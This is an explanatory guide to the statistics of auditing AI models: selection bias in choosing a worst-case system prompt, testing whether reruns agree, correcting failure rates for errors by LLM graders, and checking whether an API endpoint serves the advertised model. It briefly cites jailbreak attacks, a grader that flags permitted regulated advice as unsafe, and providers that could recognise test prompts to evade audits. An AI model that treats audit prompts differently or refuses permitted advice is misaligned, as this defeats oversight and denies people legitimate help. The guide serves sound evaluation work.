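Suppose an auditor tries 20 system prompts on the 200 items, once each, and the choice of system prompt makes no difference to the model. The true failure rate is 10% in every run, but by chance the highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 12.6%. If she publishes that run as the failure rate under the most dangerous system prompt, the extra 2.6 points are luck. Her error bar doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if she had chosen the run before seeing the results.

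Luck also inflates the top score on a leaderboard, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?*. They estimated the inflation on 14 benchmarks, and it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check their correction, they split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Over many such splits, the winner's original score was wrong by an average of 2.4 points, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

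Small tests overstate results the most. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied software that repeatedly generates new candidates, scores them and keeps the best. When the software chose among candidates using 16 items, its total improvement appeared 10.8 points larger on average than it did on 300 items not used for choosing. The gap was 6.1 points with 64 items and 1.8 with 256.

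Testers can correct for this by choosing the worst system prompt on one sample and measuring its failure rate on another. In the example, rerunning the chosen prompt would give a failure rate of about 10% on average. Sending the same 200 items again corrects for chance variation in the replies. Sending new items does this too, and also shows whether the prompt is dangerous in general or only on the original 200.

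*Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, applies the same principle to tests of what a model can do. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final measurement. With 200 items, that would leave 40 to 60. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error on 50 items is 4.2 percentage points. An auditor who wants a precise rate should write more items for the final test, even if that leaves fewer for the search.

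An auditor reporting a single harmful response doesn't need to test a fresh sample, but should state how many prompts they tried. Otherwise, readers will assume that the response was easier to get than it was.

### Deciding whether a rerun agrees with the original

Some auditors check whether the new failure rate falls inside the original 95% interval. This ignores the uncertainty in the new rate. If two audits of the same size use different items and nothing has changed, the new rate will still fall outside the original interval about one time in six.

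Auditors should test the difference between the two rates. If the audits used different items, the standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 200 new items and one reply each, that is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or 3.0 points, so the rates can differ by nearly 6 points through chance alone.

If both audits used the same items, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one result from the other for each item. This cancels out differences in difficulty between items, because a hard item is hard in both audits. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of items. In the worked example, it is 1.9 points with one reply per item in each audit and 0.6 points with ten replies.

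Repeats help more in a paired comparison than in a single audit, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between items. In Wang's example, a programming benchmark of 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable by their overall scores. Either pairing or averaging over repeats lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

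Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a change of a given size. Suppose a provider halves the failure probability of every item in the worked example, so that the rate falls from 10% to 5%. Two audits that use different items and collect one reply per item need about 430 items each to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. If both audits use the same items, they need about 270, or about 65 if they send each item ten times.

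A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the audits agree, because a small enough test would never find a difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by fixing in advance how large a difference would matter. An auditor can use the same idea in a rule for reruns:

1. Before the rerun, choose a margin, such as 3 points, below which a difference wouldn't matter.
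2. Send every original item again with the same settings, and use the same grader for both sets of responses.
3. Calculate the average difference and its 95% interval, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
4. Call the rerun consistent if the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. If it doesn't, call the rerun inconsistent when the interval excludes zero, and inconclusive when it includes zero.

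With one reply per item, the interval in the worked example extends 3.8 points on either side of the average difference, so the auditor can't call a rerun consistent at a margin of 3 points. If the rate fell from 10% to 9%, the interval would run from −4.8 to +2.8 and the result would be inconclusive. With ten replies per item in both audits, the same fall would give an interval from −2.2 to +0.2, which is within the margin, so the rerun would be consistent. If an interval excludes zero but stays within the margin, the model has probably changed, but by too little to matter.

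Small tests need an exact calculation instead of the usual interval. With one reply per item, the auditor can count the items whose verdict changed. If the model is the same, changes from pass to fail should be about as common as changes from fail to pass. In the worked example, about 15 verdicts change, and she could call the rerun inconsistent only if at least 12 changed in the same direction.

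She should also try the rule on pairs of runs of the same model from the same day. If these often come out as inconsistent, her standard error is too small. This may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% below their true size. Even with a correct standard error, about one in 20 reruns of an unchanged model will produce a false alarm, so an auditor who reruns a test every month should confirm an inconsistent result with another run before publishing it.

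## Errors made by automated graders

All the calculations so far rely on the grader marking each response correctly. A pharmacist can mark 300 responses about drug doses, but 20,000 would take her months, so auditors usually have a language model grade large sets.

The auditor writes a rubric, a set of rules for the verdict. For the drug questions, one rule might be that a response is unsafe if it recommends more than the maximum daily dose in an attached table. The auditor then uses a program to send the grader the rubric, the patient's question and the model's response, with a request for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and often a short explanation. Researchers call a model used as a grader an LLM judge.

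If the grader is also a hosted model, the audit depends on two endpoints, and either can vary from run to run or change version. If the measured failure rate rises between August and October, the tested model may have become worse or the grader stricter.

### Changing verdicts on the same response

Automated graders sometimes give different verdicts on the same answers, even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four hosted models grade the same answers ten times. When choosing the better of two answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 0.13% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 5% to 10% of the time. The changes were concentrated in close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once.

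A model's verdicts can change when it grades the same responses again, but these changes partly cancel out in the total. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, repeated 500 comparisons with a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, while the overall score moved by about one point. Choosing between two decent answers probably involves more close calls than most safety verdicts do. When *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) graded the same responses for safety three times, the average scores hardly changed. An auditor who reports a rate may therefore lose little accuracy by grading each response once, but one who publishes a single harmful response shouldn't rely on a single verdict from a model.

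Turning off sampling doesn't make a grader more accurate. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open models judged whether summaries were consistent with the original articles. For all three models, the majority verdict of three sampled runs matched human labels better than a single sampled run did. With sampling off, accuracy was slightly lower than in a typical single run with sampling on.

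A grader can also be consistently wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of 17 graders on one test. But swapping the order of the two answers it was comparing changed its verdict on 19% of items, and on 37% in a harder test.

### Disagreement between graders

Researchers often measure agreement between graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Percentage agreement can mislead when most verdicts are the same. For example, two graders who each flag 5% of responses at random will agree 90.5% of the time.

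In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade the same responses. Some responses answered requests about violence and other obvious harms. Others contained advice in regulated fields such as finance, or decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

| Question to the grader | Obvious harms | Regulated advice and decisions |
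|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Is the response safe? | 0.60 | −0.04 |

The figures are alphas for the English responses. In the bottom right cell, the graders gave matching verdicts 74% of the time, no more often than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these responses unsafe because, according to its explanations, a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which grader was right.

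Defining "safe" more precisely in the rubric should help, but the grader may not follow the definition. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 graders different definitions of safety and found that the graders seldom changed their verdicts when a definition conflicted with their own. An auditor can check for this by having the grader score some responses that the rubric allows but a cautious model would normally flag.

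The choice of grader can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based grader. According to a ChatGPT grader, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

A new version of a grader can score the same work differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score but wrote a different explanation for each one. Hosted graders change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on student essays and found that severity shifted in all five, with no consistent direction. Zhang and Yang suggest testing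 a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it.

### Disagreement with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports some of the worst results. The researchers attacked four open models, used one grader to pick out responses that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of these. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its finding that the lowest harm ratings were the most common supports the 22% figure. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, which gives a grader many chances to wrongly flag a harmless response.

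The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because the first grader had already removed the obvious refusals. The human reviewers also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to help, even if its instructions would never work, and a grader with a stricter definition would label such a response harmless. Graders should therefore make fewer errors in an ordinary audit. But the graders tended to misjudge the same responses, so a majority vote may not correct their mistakes.

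Graders can also miss failures. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that edits responses so that the correct verdict is known. When 16 records of AI agents at work were each edited to include a violation, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and three other graders caught 14 each. On most of the tests, extra spaces and blank lines caused more grading errors than paraphrasing did. Each test had only 10 to 16 examples, so the results can reveal a weakness but can't measure it precisely.

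### Correcting a failure rate for the grader's errors

If an auditor knows how often the grader is wrong, she can correct the overall rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The observed rate combines real failures and false alarms:

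observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% flags 5% of responses as unsafe. The true rate of unsafe responses is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. In 1,000 responses, about 23 are unsafe, and the grader flags 21 of them. It also flags 3% of the 977 acceptable responses, which adds 29 false alarms. More than half of the 50 flagged responses are therefore acceptable.

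The errors also distort comparisons between models. If the same grader flags 4% of a second model's responses, the first model appears to fail only 25% more often. After correction, the failure rates are 2.3% and 1.1%, so the first model fails twice as often.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that uncorrected rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the grader in this example, the uncorrected rate matches the true rate only at 23%. Most safety audits find lower rates, so this grader would usually make a model look worse than it is.

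### Uncertainty about the grader

The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate in n independent responses and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity s₀ comes from m₀ acceptable responses, and the sensitivity s₁ comes from m₁ unsafe ones. With 2,000 responses from the audit, the example gives these intervals around 2.3%.

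| Human-labelled responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 acceptable, 100 unsafe | 0% to 5.2% |
| 200 acceptable, 1,000 unsafe | 0% to 5.2% |
| 2,000 acceptable, 100 unsafe | 0.9% to 3.7% |
| Error rates known exactly | 1.2% to 3.4% |

When failures are rare, nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from specificity. A specificity of 97% means six false alarms in 200 acceptable responses. If the auditor had happened to see ten, she would have estimated 95%, and the corrected rate would have been zero. (Lee and colleagues also provide an adjusted interval that works better for small samples.)

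The figures in this example are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. It wrongly labelled three of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so its true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by recalculating the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates.

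The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate in the audit as on the labelled responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, grader accuracy varied with the tested model, the type of attack and the subject. An auditor shouldn't rely on error rates from the grader's documentation or an audit of another model without checking them on responses from her own audit. Sending each item more times doesn't solve the problem, because the grader may make the same mistake on every repeat.

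A result with no flagged responses needs careful interpretation. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions for customers, the grader caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found. If a grader's sensitivity is 20% and it flags none of 300 independent responses, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 5%, compared with 1% for a grader that catches every failure. Without human labels, the auditor can't calculate a limit.

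### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with many verdicts from a model. Suppose the grader flags 5% of all responses as unsafe. A pharmacist labels a random sample of 300 and finds that 2% are unsafe, while the grader flagged 4% of the same 300. The grader overcounted by 2 percentage points, so the auditor subtracts 2 from 5 and estimates a failure rate of 3%. A later version, described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), starts from the human rate and adds only part of the difference between the grader's two rates: 2% + λ(5% − 4%). It chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a grader whose verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels has little effect on the estimate.

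Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labelled sample that is representative of the audit's responses. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more flexible, because the auditor can add unsafe responses to the labelled set to measure sensitivity, provided they are typical of the unsafe responses in the audit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for showing that a failure rate is below a limit. Prediction-powered inference was generally better at detecting that a model's failure rate was below the limit, while estimating the grader's error rates shows what kind of mistakes it makes. The paper also found that if the grader is poor enough, the auditor does better with the human labels alone.

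### Choosing and checking a grader

A fixed rule is usually the better choice if it can settle the question. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or compare a dose with a table, and it gives everyone the same verdict every time. But a search for "I'm sorry" will miss refusals worded differently, so the auditor should check a rule against human labels as well.

If an audit needs a model as a grader, the rubric should consist of narrow questions about what is visible in the text. In the Canadian study, graders agreed far more on whether a model had refused than on whether its response was safe. Dev and colleagues also found that graders were more robust when they gave yes-or-no verdicts than when they scored essays from 1 to 6.

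In the example, the auditor could ask the pharmacist to label all 50 flagged responses, which would remove the false alarms. She also needs to check some of the 950 responses that passed, because about two of the 950 are unsafe. A random sample of 100 would probably contain neither, so the auditor should measure the grader's sensitivity separately, using known failures from earlier tests or responses edited to contain a failure.

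The auditor should use a fixed version of the grader, preferably an open model that others can download. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. Hosted graders can also be impractical for harmful material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting it for grading often got the researchers' accounts suspended.

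*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used the open grader Llama Guard instead of GPT-4 because Llama Guard had the fewest false positives and other researchers could reproduce its verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with human experts more often. Reproducible verdicts can still be wrong, and the four graders that did barely better than chance were all open models.

Auditors should also keep every response so that others can regrade it. To check whether a model changed between August and October, an auditor can grade both sets of responses with the same version of the grader and have a person label a sample from each. If the August responses now have a higher failure rate than when they were first graded, at least part of the apparent change came from the grader.

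## Checking which model answered and whether it has changed

The name of the model in an API reply is only the provider's claim about what produced the text. It can mislead an auditor in four situations:

- A reseller charges for an expensive model and sends some or all requests to a cheaper one.
- A company that hosts an open model compresses it, usually by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization). This saves memory but slightly changes the replies.
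- A developer points an alias at a new version.
- A fault in the serving software makes the right model give worse answers.

An auditor needs replies from a trusted copy of the model to detect substitution or compression, but she can detect an update or a new fault by comparing the endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones.

Asking a model what it is doesn't establish which model answered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asked several open models about their identity 500 times each. The models could name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about technical details such as size were right. A system prompt that gave a model a false identity usually changed its answer.

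### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check whether two endpoints produce the same range of replies at the same frequencies. The auditor picks about 25 prompts and collects ten replies to each from the suspect endpoint and ten from a trusted reference. In the main experiments, the prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles, and each reply was up to 50 tokens long. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, she then calculates

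D = (average within the reference) + (average within the suspect) − 2 × (average between the two).

Suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two replies from the suspect, but a reference reply and a suspect reply match at only 9. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a D of 6, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, she concludes that the endpoints differ.

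The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. The median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models, but much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When Gao and colleagues swapped in a different model, the test detected every swap except those between some closely related Llama models, of which it caught only about three quarters.

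In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to Meta's Llama models, comparing the outputs with samples from the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and samples from one of them were less varied than those from Meta's weights. A sampling setting could cause that as easily as a changed model, so a failed test doesn't prove that a company changed the model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that no provider knew of the study before its release.

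A trivial formatting difference can also cause a failure. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the two-sample test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and it reported a difference in every trial. The API left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. After they put the space back, the test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

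### Comparing replies with a local copy

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. The prompts can therefore be ordinary user questions that don't stand out from other traffic. The auditor must run a trusted copy of the model on her own computer, so the test can't be used on closed models.

She sends 100 questions to the API and has the local copy answer each one 100 times. She then scores every reply by how unusual its words are for the local model. To do this, she finds each token's rank among the local model's candidates (1 for the most probable) and averages the logarithms of the ranks over the reply. For each question, she calculates the share of local replies that score lower than the API's reply, breaking ties at random.

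If the API runs the same model, its reply is as likely to land at the 10th percentile as at the 90th, so the 100 percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If many are close to 1, the endpoint is choosing words that the real model would seldom choose. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²,

where rᵢ is the i-th smallest of the n percentiles. The sum is zero when the percentiles are perfectly even, and it grows as they bunch together.

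Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all, and averaged the power over that range. For models compressed to 4 bits, the average was 39% for Gemma 2 9B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 64% for Llama 3.2 3B. For the 8-bit versions, the averages were 5%, 5% and 13%. Even a test that could not detect substitution would raise an alarm 5% of the time. The two-sample test was also unreliable on the 8-bit versions, with averages of 4%, 9% and 16%. Hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%.

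### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

No outsider has a local copy of Claude or GPT, but an auditor who suspects a reseller can buy reference replies through a channel she trusts. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation called knowledge-boundary fingerprinting.

Some moderately obscure questions can help tell models apart, because one model answers them consistently while other models give different answers. Most large models give the same answer to a question about a well-known fact, and a very obscure question may get a different guess each time. The consistent answer doesn't have to be correct, because the test checks only whether two endpoints agree.

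1. The auditor has the reference model propose obscure facts with numerical answers, then asks about each one under several prompts and settings. She keeps the questions that always get the same answer.
2. She asks the reference the remaining questions again, counts how often it contradicts itself, and calculates an upper confidence limit for that rate.
3. She puts the same questions to the suspect. It fails if it disagrees with the stored answers significantly more often than the limit allows.

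For Claude Opus 4.6, 681 questions passed the screening, and the model contradicted its earlier answers on 4.3% of them. Allowing for uncertainty in that figure, a suspect endpoint would have to disagree on roughly 8% of the questions to fail.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 commercial endpoints. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. With only 16 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. Another 28 tests in September 2026, with newer models and new questions, also raised no false alarms, which lowers that upper limit to about 7%.

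They also put five models behind different system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, as a business might. Their method detected all 60 substitutions and passed all 30 honest endpoints. The two-sample test also detected every substitution, but it flagged 29 of the 30 honest endpoints as well. Their output probably did differ from the reference, because their instructions were different. The two-sample test is therefore useful for detecting any change in output, while knowledge-boundary questions are better for detecting a change of model. Knowledge-boundary questions are probably a poor choice for detecting compression, which Fang and colleagues include among the variations they checked for stability.

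A reseller that swaps in another model for only some requests is harder to catch. With two rounds of questions, the method had a 95% chance of detecting a budget substitute once it handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of a similar class, the share had to be 22% to 55%. The test is cheap enough to repeat, at about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra once the questions exist.

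In a field test of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, seven failed, and six of those were sold as Claude models. Two endpoints sold as Claude Opus 4.6 failed narrowly, with disagreement rates of 8.2% and 9.0%. Another platform's Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47.9% of the questions, which is hard to explain by chance. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on one.

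Testers have to trust intermediaries even for the reference. Fang and colleagues obtained their reference through OpenRouter, and the Opus 4.6 reference came from Amazon's servers instead of Anthropic's API.

### Tracking an endpoint over time

An auditor who saved an endpoint's replies last month can use them as the reference for a two-sample test today. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to look for changes if the API returns log-probabilities. The auditor sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens.

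These values vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the auditor repeats the request and compares averages:

S = (1/m) Σⱼ |aⱼ − bⱼ|,

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the average log-probabilities of token j in the earlier and later periods, and m is the number of different tokens. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large S could be by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues altered five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing weights, and compared the 290 altered versions with the originals. S was higher for an altered version than for an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 87.8% for a test with 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for the two-sample test. Log-probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests using log-probabilities would cost $0.14 a year, compared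 with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the two-sample test.

They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said it makes changes regularly. Some changes may be harmless. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a small change to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

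Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Anthropic's API didn't offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. Tracking also doesn't show what changed, and an endpoint that has served the wrong model since the first day will look stable.

The table shows which tests an auditor can use for closed models.

| Test | Reference it needs | Works for closed models? | Best at detecting |
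|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample comparison | A trusted endpoint, or saved replies from the same one | Yes | Any change in the range of replies |
| Rank-based uniformity | A local copy of the model | No | 4-bit compression, hidden system prompts, other models |
| Knowledge-boundary questions | A trusted endpoint | Yes | A different model |
| Log-probability tracking | The same endpoint's past | Yes, if the API returns log-probabilities | Very small changes |

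None of these tests can establish that a developer is serving the closed model it describes, because the developer controls the only reference that testers could compare it with. An outside auditor can show that Anthropic's endpoint has changed since June, but not that it was serving the advertised model in June.

### Why these tests can fail

Cai and colleagues tested several methods and concluded that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to hide a substitution. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four open models from their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right between 48% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time in earlier work.

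Benchmark scores were also of little use for detecting substitution. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8%. The researchers also ran two open models locally with random sampling turned off and sent the same 100 questions to several API services. The API outputs never exactly matched the local ones, so a mismatch in wording is weak evidence of substitution.

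The two-sample test did worse here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Its power stayed below 20% against 8-bit versions of smaller models. It worked better with larger models, but its power fell to about 5%, its false-alarm rate, when only 20% of replies came from the compressed version.

Newer tests have improved on some of these results, and knowledge-boundary questions can detect partial substitution by a different model. But a provider that recognises test prompts can treat them differently from other traffic. Fresh prompts that resemble ordinary requests are harder to recognise, though Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Fang and colleagues say their method offers no security against a provider that recognises every test question. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware attestation, in which the provider's processors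 produce signed evidence of what they ran.

A test can also fail because its designers tuned it on too few examples. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried to identify related models from the prompt token counts that an API reports. If two models use the same tokenizer, their counts for any text should differ only by a fixed amount, which comes from hidden instructions. Chen sent 30 texts to both models in each pair and calculated the share of texts for which the counts differed by the most common amount.

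In 12 development pairs, this score perfectly separated models of the same family from unrelated ones. Chen then fixed the threshold and tested 12 new pairs, but rate limits, account restrictions and missing token counts made six unusable. The test rejected both usable pairs of unrelated models but identified only two of the four related pairs, a sensitivity of 50%. With so few pairs, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The missed pairs came from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, whose members may not all share a tokenizer or wrap requests in the same way. A constant difference is therefore good evidence of a shared tokenizer, but an inconsistent one doesn't show that the models are unrelated.

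Token counts helped to identify Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name on August 20, 2026. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) first compared Ox Alpha's input and output limits with a catalogue of 422 models, which left six candidates. On a set of 20 texts, Ox Alpha's token counts were always exactly 75 higher than those of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Three unrelated models also had a nearly constant difference on short prompts, but not on the full set. GLM-5.2 matched as well as GLM-5.3, so the choice between the two versions depended on their published limits. Three days after the analysis, Z.ai revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. This is the only time an official announcement has confirmed Xi's method. Any intermediary could defeat the method by rewriting the token counts.

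### Evidence from unofficial resale services

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where the replies come from. These services often sell to customers in countries that the models' developers don't serve. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested eight models on each of three services using LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model.

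The strength of this evidence depends on how often LLMmap fails honest endpoints. Zhang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 3%, but on only three honest endpoints. At that rate, about one of 24 honest endpoints would fail. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, LLMmap failed 5 of 16 honest endpoints, a rate that would produce seven or eight failures in 24. The 3% rate is probably more accurate for Zhang and colleagues' study, because they had updated LLMmap's database with the models they were testing and it correctly identified all eight official endpoints.

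The 11 failures also don't all look like fraud. In four cases, the closest match was a model from another developer, as when two services' GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two endpoints advertised as DeepSeek's reasoning model matched the non-reasoning version, which is cheaper to run. In the other five cases, the match was a closely related model, sometimes a better one. One service's GPT-5 mini matched the full GPT-5, which a reseller would have little reason to supply at the lower price.

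Even the GPT-5 cases are uncertain. On a mathematics competition, those two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, a much smaller gap than expected from a 9-billion-parameter model. LLMmap may have correctly detected that these endpoints weren't serving GPT-5 normally but misidentified what they were serving.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the three services, even though LLMmap matched all three to the right model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced or turned off the model's reasoning to save money. An auditor who buys access through an intermediary should therefore compare the model's performance with the official endpoint's, as well as checking its identity.

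Resale services can make a model look safer than it is. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies had an average harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and 0.67 to 0.68 through three resale services. An auditor who used one of these services would have underestimated the risk to Google's own customers.

A successful check covers only the period when it was run, because a reseller can change suppliers at any time. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few identity questions into the audit every day or every few thousand requests. Auditors can avoid resellers by buying access directly from the developer, but the developer's own faults and updates can still affect the audit.

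### Faults and updates at the developer

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults that overlapped during August and early September. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second, a configuration error on other servers, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, a compiler bug, could make the software miss the most probable token. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its own evaluations hadn't detected the decline users were reporting.

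Knowledge-boundary questions probably wouldn't have revealed these faults, because the right model was still answering. Rerunning the original audit might not have revealed them either, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same servers. One auditor could have received many poor replies while another received none. Spreading an audit over several days makes it less likely that a brief fault will dominate the results. An auditor who records the time of every request can also compare those times with any faults the provider later discloses.

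When a developer releases a new version of a model, auditors can disagree about what a change in the results means. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first draft reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

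The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test and measured a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. They had also reported that much less of the June version's code ran without editing than the March version's, but the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which their test counted as a failure.

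The study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which matters to a business whose software depends on it. It didn't show that the model had lost an ability. It also wasn't evidence that OpenAI had altered a fixed snapshot, because the two versions were publicly identified as different, as Chauvin and colleagues note.

### When a snapshot is retired

An auditor can avoid unannounced alias updates by requesting a dated snapshot, but providers eventually retire snapshots. After that, nobody outside the company can rerun the audit, and safe answers from a newer model don't show that the original finding was wrong.

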